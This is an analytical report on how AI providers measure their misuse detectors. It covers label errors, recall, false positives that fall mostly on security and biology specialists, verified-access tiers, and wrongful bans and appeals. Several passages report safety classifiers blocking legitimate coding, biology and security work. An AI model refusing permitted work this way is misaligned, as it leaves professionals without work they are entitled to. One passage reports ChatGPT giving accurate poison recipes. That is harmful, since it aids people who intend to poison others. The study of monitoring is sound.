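Red-team tests can also underestimate a detector's recall. Many people who misuse a model make no effort to hide it, and Anthropic regards openly malicious intent as often a sign that an actor is not very sophisticated. A detector may catch nearly all such users and still do badly against professional testers. Since nobody knows the mix of careless and careful attackers on a real service, a red-team result can't be converted into the detector's overall recall there.

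### Labels that a model wrote

Reflection AI also used a language model to label its data. The model divided each session into passages and, for each one, worked through a fixed set of questions based on the company's cyber policy. If it was unsure of an answer, it could follow the branches for both possible answers. A passage got a label only if every branch led to the same verdict. Few passages failed this test, so excluding them can't have changed the results much.

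A bigger concern is that the same procedure labelled both the training and test data. If the labelling model misses a certain type of attack, the probe learns to miss it too, and the test counts that miss as correct. The Kimi K3 monitor had the policy in its prompt but was not trained on these labels, so some of the probe's lead may come from matching the labelling model's labels rather than from recognising misuse better.

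Wrong labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. The probe flagged 21% of the passages labelled harmless in harmful sessions, compared with 0.8% in sessions that were harmless throughout. When the researchers read flagged passages from the harmful sessions, many appeared to be harmful, so some of these "false positives" were probably correct.

On live traffic, label errors would distort measured recall far more, because malicious accounts are so rare. Suppose a provider has a model label all 10 million accounts in the main example. The model correctly labels all 100 malicious accounts but also mislabels one innocent account in 1,000, so it labels about 10,100 accounts malicious. The detector has flagged 90 of the 100 malicious accounts, so its true recall is 90%. If it has also flagged 10 of the mislabelled accounts, its measured recall is 100 out of 10,100, or about 1%. If the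 detector makes the same mistakes as the labelling model and has flagged all the mislabelled accounts, its measured recall is 99.9%.

### Checking against tips from outside

Security companies, other AI developers and governments sometimes tell a provider about malicious users. The provider can then check how many of them its detector had flagged before the tip. If it had flagged 12 of 20, its estimated recall is 60%, although with only 20 cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

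This estimate is fair only if the users outsiders report are as easy to detect as the rest. Outsiders mostly notice people who have already done something visible, such as attacking a company's network, and are unlikely to hear of someone who privately asks a chatbot about toxins. If careless attackers are easier for everyone to spot, the tips contain too many of them and the estimate is too high. If the tips mostly concern state hacking groups that hide well, the estimate may be too low for everyone else.

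OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) describes how the company banned accounts potentially associated with hacking groups linked to North Korea after a tip from an industry partner. The users had asked for help with code for brute-force attacks on remote desktop connections, phishing aimed at cryptocurrency investors, and other intrusion tools. OpenAI says that the model either refused or gave them no novel capability. It doesn't say whether its monitoring had flagged any of these accounts before the tip, so outsiders can't tell whether the monitoring caught or missed the misuse. The refusals aren't evidence that it flagged them, because a model can refuse a request without anything being recorded against the account.

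Providers could publish this figure fairly easily. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. If the company records which source produced the first lead in each case and which flags the account already had, it has most of the data it needs to calculate the figure.

A collection of known cases cannot be used to measure how much misuse goes undetected, because it leaves out everyone who was never found. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and included only bans with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Such a set is useful for studying attackers' techniques, but testing a detector on it would only measure how well the detector finds people whom the company had already caught.

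### When nobody knows what the user wanted

Every method so far assumes that someone who looks closely enough can tell whether an account is malicious, but some OpenAI bans that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2026 show that this isn't always true.

In *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, Pearl (2026) writes that the *Journal* described "hundreds" of users around the world who had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries concerned poisons. Experts on biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers deadly accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It said it refers such queries to law enforcement when it considers them a credible real-world danger. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*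 adds that executives had reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals might block health researchers.

The experts' review is good evidence that the safeguards failed, since the model shouldn't give anyone an accurate recipe for a poison, but it is weak evidence of what the users intended. A crime novelist, a bored student and a would-be murderer could all ask the same question, and neither article reports that anyone found out why these users asked. OpenAI's decision not to contact the police suggests that it saw no credible threat in these cases, though it may have misjudged them.

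Nearly all of the bans may therefore have been correct if we define false positives by the content of the requests, but most may have been wrong if we define them by what the users wanted.

Anthropic has the same difficulty with its biology cases. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic says it does not claim that they intended harm. One of them used Claude to build an atlas of venom peptides, with the stated goal of developing painkillers and other medicines, although some of the molecules could also lead to paralytic agents. The company's biology classifier let most of this work through because it mainly targets help that would let novices make known weapons. Anthropic banned the account for evading its regional restrictions. If Anthropic counted every banned account as malicious when testing the classifier, this one would be a miss, even though the classifier worked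 as designed and nobody has shown that the researcher meant harm.

One remedy is to add a third label for cases in which the purpose is unknown and to report precision as a range. Suppose a provider has banned 300 accounts over questions about poisons. Investigators establish a harmful purpose for 20 and a harmless one for 100, and can't tell for the other 180. Precision is then between 7%, if all 180 had a harmless purpose, and 67%, if all had a harmful one. The range is wide, but any single number would depend on a guess about those 180 people. Appeals can narrow the range a little, though only for users who appeal and can prove what they were doing.

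## Security and biology researchers: why they are flagged more often and what verified access changes

Detectors flag penetration testers, virologists and toxicologists most often because their work requires them to write about attacks, pathogens and poisons. Their purpose is also the hardest to judge from a transcript. Because they make up a small share of users, a provider can report a low average false positive rate while repeatedly flagging many of them.

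### What an average hides

The detector in an earlier example wrongly flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Suppose 1% of a provider's 10 million users do work that resembles misuse, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of their exchanges. For the average to stay at 0.05%, it must wrongly flag only about 0.03% of everyone else's. In the table, each user has 1,000 exchanges and the provider bans anyone who collects three flags.

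| | Specialists | Everyone else | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 9,900,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Exchanges wrongly flagged | 2% | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| Expected flags per user | 20 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Innocent users banned | 100,000 | 37,000 | 137,000 |

A toxicologist among the specialists should expect about 20 flags. Her chance of getting fewer than three, and so avoiding a ban, is about one in 2.6 million. A five-flag rule would spare only one such toxicologist in 67,000. Letting old flags expire helps her more, but if she spreads her exchanges over 50 weeks and only flags from the same week count together, she still has about a 30% chance of a ban within the year, compared with about 7 in a million for a user with the average rate.

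Specialists are 1% of the users here but receive 73% of the wrongful bans. The total of 137,000 wrongful bans is close to the 144,000 that the same rule produced when the detector treated everyone alike, so a provider that tracked only the total would not notice that most of them fall on specialists.

The 2% is invented, and the real gap between specialists and other users may be smaller. Reflection AI's probe for cyber misuse flagged harmless sessions from the company's deployment data about twelve times as often as harmless coding sessions. Many of those deployment sessions were close to misuse.

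The attacker in an earlier example set off the detector at the same two per cent rate as the toxicologist. A provider that sees only the flags therefore can't tell them apart, however long it waits. It needs information from outside the conversation, such as where the toxicologist works.

### Complaints about Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with an updated classifier for its usage policy. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, a summary of reporting by The Register, counts over 30 complaints that month on the public GitHub page for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Users wrote that the classifier had flagged ordinary software development, computational structural biology and teaching material for a cybersecurity lab. One complaint concerned prompts in Russian. Another was that, for API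 requests, the system ignored exemptions Anthropic had already approved for security work.

These reports come from users, and their number is weak evidence of how often the classifier was wrong. Most people who are blocked don't file a report, and some who do may be mistaken about the cause. Complaints had been rising since October 2025, possibly in part because the number of users grew.

A customer of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several developers, posted *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* on its forum. Someone who appeared to be on Cursor's staff attributed the errors to Anthropic's moderation and said other customers were also seeing "a lot of false positives on legit code". Cursor passes on errors to many customers, so this reply supports the complaints better than one person's report would, but it includes no number.

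### What OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed

Both companies acknowledge in general terms that their safeguards obstruct legitimate specialists. When OpenAI introduced its first verified access programme for security work in February 2026, its *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that developers and security professionals "may be impacted" while the company calibrated its classifiers. By April, some of its security partners had told the company that earlier GPT models sometimes refused dual-use questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described high refusal rates for many defenders across frontier models but gave no figures.

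Anthropic has acknowledged high fallback rates for cybersecurity on Fable 5, but it has not said how many of those fallbacks interrupt professional security work.

The evidence is clearest for biology, because Anthropic blocks that work on purpose. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* noted the contradiction when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June as a tool for drug discovery but sent biology and chemistry questions to an older model. Anthropic loosened the biology classifier in August but still wrote that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". That month the company also offered laboratories up to $50,000 in credits per project, but its *Expanding support for scientists* limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus-class models for the time being.

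OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also acknowledges that the standard safeguards on the company's models "can create high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial.

If a provider counted deliberate fallbacks as strikes against a toxicologist's account, it would be punishing her for its own policy. A strike rule should therefore count only requests that are suspicious for someone in the user's field.

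### Measured and asserted costs

Blocks may waste specialists' working time, delay the repair of software flaws, discourage people from asking about legitimate topics, or lead them to use models with fewer safeguards. These harms are plausible, but hardly anyone has measured them.

The available measurements, such as the 85% drop in Fable 5's biology fallbacks, count interruptions rather than lost work. The weaker model may answer a routine question just as well, but a user designing a molecule may lose the main reason for paying for the stronger one.

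The argument that blocking defenders delays fixes comes largely from OpenAI. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says attackers will use AI at unprecedented speed and defenders have little time to prepare. OpenAI sells the product it recommends as the answer, and it gives no count of flaws that stayed open because a classifier blocked the person fixing them. It could estimate part of this delay by comparing how long the same security teams take to confirm and patch flaws before and after they get verified access.

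Avoidance is harder to detect, because a student who never asks about toxins doesn't trigger a flag. OpenAI's extra account-level checks for GPT-5.6 gave users a reason to avoid such topics, but it is unknown whether many did.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that blocks push people towards other models. A reply on Cursor's forum advised a blocked customer to switch to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6, but this doesn't show how many people switch. If specialists leave, the provider's average false positive rate falls even though its detector hasn't improved.

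The case for blocking a request can also be weaker when other models present the same risks. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company who now works for the AI security firm Corridor, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5 in June. According to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), he found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. If he is right, blocking such a request delays defenders, while attackers can easily switch to another model.

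### The providers' case

Anthropic argues that blocking many biologists is acceptable because some of the blocked requests could help someone cause a catastrophe. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks and could give an attacker capabilities unavailable elsewhere. It also cites the 2026 threat assessment by US intelligence agencies, which judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes.

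The case for blocking both attackers and defenders is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, where blocking defenders loses more. A defender who learns about a software flaw can often patch it within days, which makes the attacker's knowledge of it useless, whereas developing a new vaccine takes much longer.

OpenAI largely accepts this reasoning for cybersecurity. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues against restricting powerful models to very few partners, because criminals will use whatever tools they can get. The company proposes instead to give trusted defenders more permissive models, with stricter checks and monitoring as the models become more powerful. Anthropic has adopted a similar system.

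### A separate threshold for checked professionals

Suppose 50,000 professionals account for half of the 10,000 false flags in the main example. The detector then wrongly flags 10% of the professionals and about 0.05% of everyone else, a ratio of 200 to 1.

If the provider can verify which users are professionals, it can apply a higher threshold to them. In the earlier trade-off table, moving from the middle threshold to the very high one cut false flags by 99%. The same cut would reduce the professionals' false flags from 5,000 to about 50 and the total from 10,000 to about 5,050. The share of flags that are correct would rise from 0.9% to about 1.8%.

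The other 9.95 million users would not benefit directly, because their threshold would stay the same and they would still receive 5,000 false flags. However, the provider would have half of its false positive budget left over.

The provider could use the drop in false flags from verified access to lower the general threshold until the total number of false flags was back at 10,000. In the trade-off table, a tenfold increase in false flags caught six of the ten malicious accounts that the detector had missed, so a doubling might catch about two. Doing this would also double an ordinary user's chance of being wrongly flagged. Verified access can therefore greatly reduce the burden on professionals, but it gives the provider only a little extra recall.

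A separate threshold makes sense because the same request is stronger evidence of misuse from some people than from others. Suppose every malicious hacker asks for a working exploit, along with 80% of penetration testers and one in 10,000 other users. The request then multiplies the odds of misuse by 10,000 if it comes from an unknown member of the public, but by only 1.25 if it comes from a known penetration tester, because most penetration testers ask for the same thing.

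### Who qualifies, and for what

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak, with two tiers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three since October 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main permitted uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |
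| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Security operations, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |

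An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. They must also register a physical security key for signing in, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. OpenAI may ask organisations about their security work and how they plan to use the model. Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

The checks in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* become stricter with each tier. An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID and describe their security work, and may also have to take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm applying for Red Team Access can qualify with a recognised accreditation, full membership of an international association of incident response teams, or recent credit for reporting a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without such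 proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference, contract or report. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation with the US government.

Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and requests with a stated malicious purpose, among other things. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic blocked in the morning and approved three hours later. It still considered the block "the right call", and guessed that the deciding factor was public work tied to a specific organisation.

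The Life Sciences Verification Program does something similar for biology. Anthropic says it gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. In September 2026 it was invitation-only, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*. Researchers can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* they must meet the programme's own eligibility criteria to be approved. Approval for security work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards, so someone who studies attacks on laboratory equipment might need both approvals.

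OpenAI's equivalent for biology, *Trusted Access for Life Sciences*, is aimed at institutions. Applicants must have a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation, and authority to apply on its behalf. OpenAI uses this information to distinguish well-governed laboratories from people with no legitimate scientific need.

Verified users can still face false positives. Anthropic warns approved users that classifiers may still block permitted work, and OpenAI gives a similar warning. Many of OpenAI's looser safeguards also don't apply to its newest models. Daybreak Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra unless their organisation has Red approval.

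### Researchers left outside

The penetration tester from the first section wanted an exploit for a client's server. As an individual, she can apply to Anthropic only for Defense Access, which covers confirming a vulnerability but not developing exploits. If she has registered a one-person firm, the firm can apply for Red Team Access, but it would probably need an accreditation or a CVE credit in its own name, because the alternative requires two certified testers. Even then, she would need separate approval to use the model for client work. OpenAI would also turn her down for Daybreak Red if she applied as an individual.

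Freelancers may do exactly the same work as researchers at a firm, but some of their disadvantage in getting verified access is hard to avoid, because a provider can check more about an organisation. A firm has a registration number, published reports and clients who can vouch for it, and it has more to lose if an employee misuses the model.

The first named participants in OpenAI's programme were mostly large companies. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists banks such as Citi and Goldman Sachs alongside technology and security firms such as Cisco and CrowdStrike. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for other defenders and plans to reach small hospitals, schools and water utilities through security companies that serve them.

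Independent researchers who use Claude through another company's software may also be unable to apply for verification through that company. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer asked how to apply and learned that only enterprise teams could do so through Cursor.

Foreign researchers face restrictions that have little to do with their own conduct. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said the company considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert its access or force it to share that access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These may be sensible precautions against hostile states, but an honest researcher in an affected country can't satisfy them by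 supplying better documents. In June, the US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went further and excluded all foreign nationals.

People who can't get verified may be worse off than they would be without the programme. Suppose 10,000 of the 50,000 professionals in the example remain unverified. They still produce 1,000 false flags, bringing the general population's total to about 6,000. If the provider then lowers the general threshold until the total returns to 10,000, and everyone's rate rises in proportion, an unverified professional's chance of a false flag increases from 10% to about 17%.

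Verified access also makes requests from a legitimate tester who remains unverified look more suspicious. If four in five legitimate testers get verified and no attackers do, the odds that an exploit request from an unverified account is misuse rise fivefold, even though her work has not changed.

### Stolen accounts and malicious insiders

A verified account is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one, and a few bad accounts can greatly raise the base rate among verified users. If just one of the 50,000 is malicious, the rate is 2 in 100,000, twice that of the main example.

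If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, as assumed earlier, the provider should block an exploit request from a verified tester once more than about four of the 50,000 accounts are malicious. At that limit, blocking and allowing the request carry equal expected harm, even though the request multiplies the odds that the account is malicious by only 1.25. If a wrongful block harms a professional ten times as much as an ordinary user, the limit rises to about 40. The weighting is invented, but these figures show how good the checks have to be for the looser threshold to make sense.

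Providers try to make verified accounts hard to steal. OpenAI requires a physical key, which protects individuals against most phishing because a copied password is no longer enough to sign in. Anthropic requires organisations in its Defense tier to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and it will stop accepting API keys in that tier from 15 December 2026. Neither measure stops an approved employee from misusing the account or letting someone else use it.

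An identity check can confirm that an applicant is a real penetration tester, but it can't rule out that she will later turn malicious. If she does, the higher threshold for verified users makes her harder to detect. A provider that used the trade-off table's very high threshold for verified users would miss a malicious one 60% of the time instead of 10%.

The effect on overall recall looks small. If one of the 100 malicious users is verified, recall falls from 90% to 89.5%, and if ten are, it falls to 85%. The average is misleading here too, because a malicious professional has skills that most attackers lack and access to a less restricted model. Missing one could matter more than missing several novices.

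Providers compensate partly by monitoring verified users more closely. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data, except for some organisations with an existing exemption. It offers the programme on Amazon Bedrock only to exempt organisations, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated flags. OpenAI compares suspicious activity with threat intelligence to look for compromised accounts, and can downgrade or remove a user's access. This spares honest professionals many blocks, but reviewers may not catch a malicious insider until after the model has written an exploit.

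### Approvals that disappeared in August 2026

On 19 August 2026, several people reported losing their Daybreak Blue access in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. They said the verification page had reset, as if they had never applied. One had had access for only one day, and several said they had received no warning.

OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would need to verify again. It later wrote in its troubleshooting guide, "This was our error, and we're sorry for the disruption." Five researchers also told TechCrunch that they had lost access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI told one of them that the problem was "an issue on our end". OpenAI had paused some of its model training the same week,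 but SentiSense found no evidence connecting the two.

OpenAI has confirmed the revocations and accepted the blame, but the reports of failed attempts to regain access come from users. Some wrote that they failed the new check after passing the old one, and that they could not try again after three attempts. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) is a post by a user who had been using the programme for over a month. After the second check found the account ineligible, OpenAI's support staff reportedly said they could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result.

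OpenAI says it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected accounts, which could mean two things. The issue may have erased valid approvals, in which case the people who failed the second check were probably wrongly excluded. Or the original process may have approved people who did not meet the requirements, in which case some of the later rejections were correct under the programme's rules. OpenAI has not said how many people lost access or how many got it back.

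Either way, the fault lay in the verification process, since the detector had not mistaken these users for attackers. Verification is also a form of classification, and it has the same problem with base rates. Suppose 50,000 legitimate professionals and 50 malicious people apply, and the process rejects 2% of the professionals and 90% of the malicious applicants. It would turn away 1,000 professionals and 45 malicious applicants, so about 96% of the people it rejected would be legitimate. OpenAI lets some people try again, but its support staff can't override a final decision or explain the checks behind it.

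## Wrongful bans and appeals

A researcher who fails an identity check can still use the provider's standard models, but closing an account cuts the user off from the whole service and often from the work stored in it.

### What a ban takes away

In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a computer science student describes losing access to debugging threads, discussions of papers and notes on experiments. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, but it may restrict the export depending on the violation. According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated*, banned OpenAI users can request a copy of their data through the company's privacy portal.

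A ban can also block access to a subscription or prepaid credits, and it can stop a business's product from working. *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?* reports that OpenAI closed a personal ChatGPT account and an API account on the same day. The API account ran a small private bot that wrote video scripts. If this happened to a company with paying customers, its customers would also lose the product, despite not being accused of anything.

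Sometimes the provider also reports the user to the authorities. OpenAI, for example, refers some cases of possible violence to law enforcement. A mistaken referral could put an innocent person under investigation, and restoring the account later wouldn't undo that.

### Hash matches and classifier finds

How likely such a report is to be wrong depends heavily on the evidence behind it, as child-safety reports illustrate. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such cases. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers to a child. (These categories add up to 254 fewer than the total, a difference that Anthropic doesn't explain.)

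A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file. Anthropic compares the hashes of uploaded images with those of known abuse images, so a match is almost certainly an image that somebody has already identified. The classifier is used to detect abuse material that is not in the database of known images, so it has to classify unfamiliar images by what they show. A parent's photo of a child in the bath might set off the classifier but would be very unlikely to match the hash of a known abuse image.

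Suppose, for illustration, that one uploaded image in 100,000 is abuse material, half of that material is in the database, and one harmless image in a billion produces a false match. Hash matching would then produce about 5,000 correct matches for every false one. With a classifier as accurate as the detector in the main example, only about one in 112 flags would be correct. A hash match may therefore justify a ban and a report almost by itself, while a classifier's flag needs further review. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act that it temporarily removes an image flagged by a classifier, and that a human moderator decides whether the image is illegal before the company reports it.

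No database of hashes exists for requests to write an exploit or grow a virus, so providers have to detect most cyber and biological misuse with classifiers. Their bans for such misuse therefore rest on weaker evidence than a hash match.

Anthropic's child-safety totals also show how a change in detection can look like a change in behaviour. The company reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024 and 613 in the first half of 2025, when it used only hash matching. It reported 5,005 in the next half-year, by which time it was also using classifiers. The latest total, 15,079, counts reports instead of pieces of content, so the increase doesn't measure how much more abuse material people uploaded.

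### Four half-years of bans

The main public evidence of mistaken bans over text is the outcome of appeals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for child-safety reports (126,597 in the first half of 2026) and government requests for data, but not for bans or appeals. Anthropic publishes all three relevant counts.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per ban | Overturns per appeal | Overturns per ban |
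|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while overturns rose 25-fold. If appeals had succeeded at the earlier rate, Anthropic would have overturned about 13,000 bans instead of 42,000.

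A larger share of the bans may have been wrong, or the reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. Anthropic may have made one big error and corrected it through appeals, or closed more accounts on grounds that users can easily disprove, such as their location. The totals fit all of these explanations. The rows also don't follow a fixed set of cases, because Anthropic may receive an appeal in June and decide it in July.

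### From overturns to wrongful bans

The 42,000 overturns are a rough floor for the number of wrongful bans. The floor is rough because Anthropic may have reversed some correct bans, either out of leniency or because a malicious user fooled the reviewer. The true number is probably higher, since some wronged users never appeal and others appeal and lose. If every overturn corrected a real mistake, then

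wrongful bans = overturns / (share of wronged users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

Anthropic publishes neither share. The table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| Wronged users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans, January–June 2026 | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 840,000 | 7.4% |
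| 3.5% | 100% | 1.2 million | 10.6% |
| 3.5% | 50% | 2.4 million | 21% |

The fourth row extrapolates the 10.6% success rate to all 11.4 million bans. This assumes that wrongly banned users appeal no more often than other banned users, and that reviewers recognise every mistake brought to them.

Wrongly banned users probably appeal more often than others, because they have more hope of winning. A spammer who loses 1,000 disposable accounts has little reason to file 1,000 appeals. If 10 million of the bans hit disposable accounts whose owners never appealed, all 398,000 appeals would have come from the other 1.4 million. Applying the 10.6% success rate to that group gives about 148,000 wrongful bans. But the true number could also exceed 1.2 million, because reviewers reject some valid appeals. The figures support a claim of tens of thousands of wrongful bans in six months, but they don't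 establish whether there were more than a million.

Anthropic could narrow this range easily because its bans, unlike missed misuse, are already recorded. It could review 2,000 randomly chosen bans afresh, whether or not the users had appealed. At ten minutes each, this would take about 330 hours. If 10.6% of all bans were wrong, the sample would typically give a range of about 9% to 12%, leaving aside cases the reviewers couldn't decide.

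### Why the figures don't measure a misuse detector

Anthropic can ban accounts for reasons other than what people ask Claude, so even an exact count of wrongful bans wouldn't give the precision of its misuse classifiers. In its February and August 2025 reports, Anthropic (2025) listed only usage policy violations as grounds for enforcement. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its rules on supported regions. The company doesn't break bans down by ground, so some of the later increase in bans may have nothing to do with what people asked Claude.

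Suppose 400,000 of the 11.4 million bans were for misuse and the rest were for violating location or other terms. Anthropic could then have reversed anywhere from 0% to 10.5% of its misuse bans, depending on how many of the 42,000 overturned bans were for misuse.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives much more detail about individual cases, but the company chose them because they were notable and new, and says they aren't typical of misuse. Readers therefore have totals that aren't broken down by reason and explanations of a few unusual cases, but no description of an ordinary ban. They would learn far more from the number of bans, appeals and overturned bans for each reason than from the present totals.

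### How an appeal works

Anthropic has an appeal form for banned users and lets members of a paused organisation request a review. In its instructions, it doesn't promise a specific explanation of the ban or say whether the first decision on an appeal is final, but it warns that replies are slower than usual.

OpenAI normally emails the user about the deactivation with an appeal link, and it has a web form for people who can't get into their email. OpenAI asks for the user and organisation IDs, context about how the person used the service and, if someone may have stolen the account, the relevant dates. It says in its *UK Online Safety Act* information that it aims to finish most reviews within 10 business days.

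In its 2024 report, OpenAI said that a human agent reviews appeals. It also said that an automated system tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and may close the account after repeated misuse, though the individual violations behind a closure "typically" come from manual review. Some users doubt that a person sees their appeal. The owner of the video-script bot claims that a rejection arrived within seconds. A person could hardly have read an account's history in that time, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a person reviewed the appeal, and the company's practice may have changed since 2024.

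Reviewing every appeal by hand is feasible, even for Anthropic. At ten minutes each, its 398,000 appeals would take about 66,000 hours, or 88 reviewers over six months if each works on cases for 126 hours a month. Reviewing every ban before it took effect would require far more reviewers. Reviewing appeals also focuses reviewers' time on the users who object, who can supply evidence missing from the transcript.

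As with flagged accounts, the base rate can mislead people who review appeals. In the second half of 2025, a reviewer who rejected every appeal without reading it would have made the same decision as Anthropic 97% of the time.

### "Cyber abuse" deactivations at OpenAI

Several people, including the security-industry recruiter who pasted in candidates' résumés, have complained on OpenAI's forum about losing accounts for "cyber abuse". The recruiter's post, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, says that OpenAI rejected the appeal with a standard message and would "no longer consider additional requests to appeal this case". It also refers to a broader wave of such mistakes. *Account Deactivated for "Cyber Abuse"* also denies any malicious activity and asks for a human review.

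These users' claims are unconfirmed, and people who did attack computer systems could write the same posts. But the recruiter gave an explanation specific enough to check, and offered job advertisements and the original prompts as evidence. An OpenAI representative moved the case to a support ticket, so the supposedly final rejection may not have ended the case. The outcome isn't public.

### Mistakes that the companies admitted

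In June 2026 OpenAI mistakenly suspended an undisclosed number of accounts. OpenAI wrote on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended" and that it was restoring access and working through the effects on subscriptions and credits. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the status log, dates the incident to 5 June and gives its length as 2 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI emailed the affected users after restoring their accounts.

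Some people say the repair missed them. The computer science student reports a ban on the same day and several days of unanswered appeals. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a reply to another user suggests that OpenAI may have processed that person's appeal before the broader fix. The reply dates the mass suspension to 5 July, probably a slip for 5 June. According to *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*, forum users also described broken integrations in products they sold to customers and automatic rejections of their appeals.

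The incident gives two more reasons why the number of successful appeals can understate the number of wrongful bans. If a company finds a fault and restores thousands of accounts at once, those corrections may not appear in its appeal statistics. An appeal reviewer who relies on a faulty record may also uphold a ban because of the same error that caused it.

Google made a similar admission in November. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a developer wrote that Google had disabled his account while he was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, its AI coding tool. Millions of people saw the post, and many took it as proof that using Google's AI could make them lose their email. Google replied that the suspension was "a mistake on our part" and had nothing to do with AI use. Its systems for detecting hijacked accounts had produced a false positive.

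The case shows how much more harm a false positive does when one account covers many services, though it isn't evidence about Google's misuse classifiers. Losing a Google account can mean losing email, photos and the means to reset passwords elsewhere. Google says that when someone misuses Gemini or Antigravity, it normally gives a warning and then disables only that service. This sensibly limits the harm from a mistaken misuse ban, although other automated systems can still lock the whole account.

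The developer got his account back within a day, but his post had gone viral and someone at Google DeepMind had replied to him. Sharma points out that most people have only the appeal form. Several developers said they would keep Gemini away from their main accounts, so a well-publicised mistake can drive away people who were never flagged.

### What EU law requires

Under the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act, a service's duties on explanations, complaints and error rates depend on its type. Intermediary services are the broadest category. They include hosting services, which store information that users provide, and online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread that information to the public.

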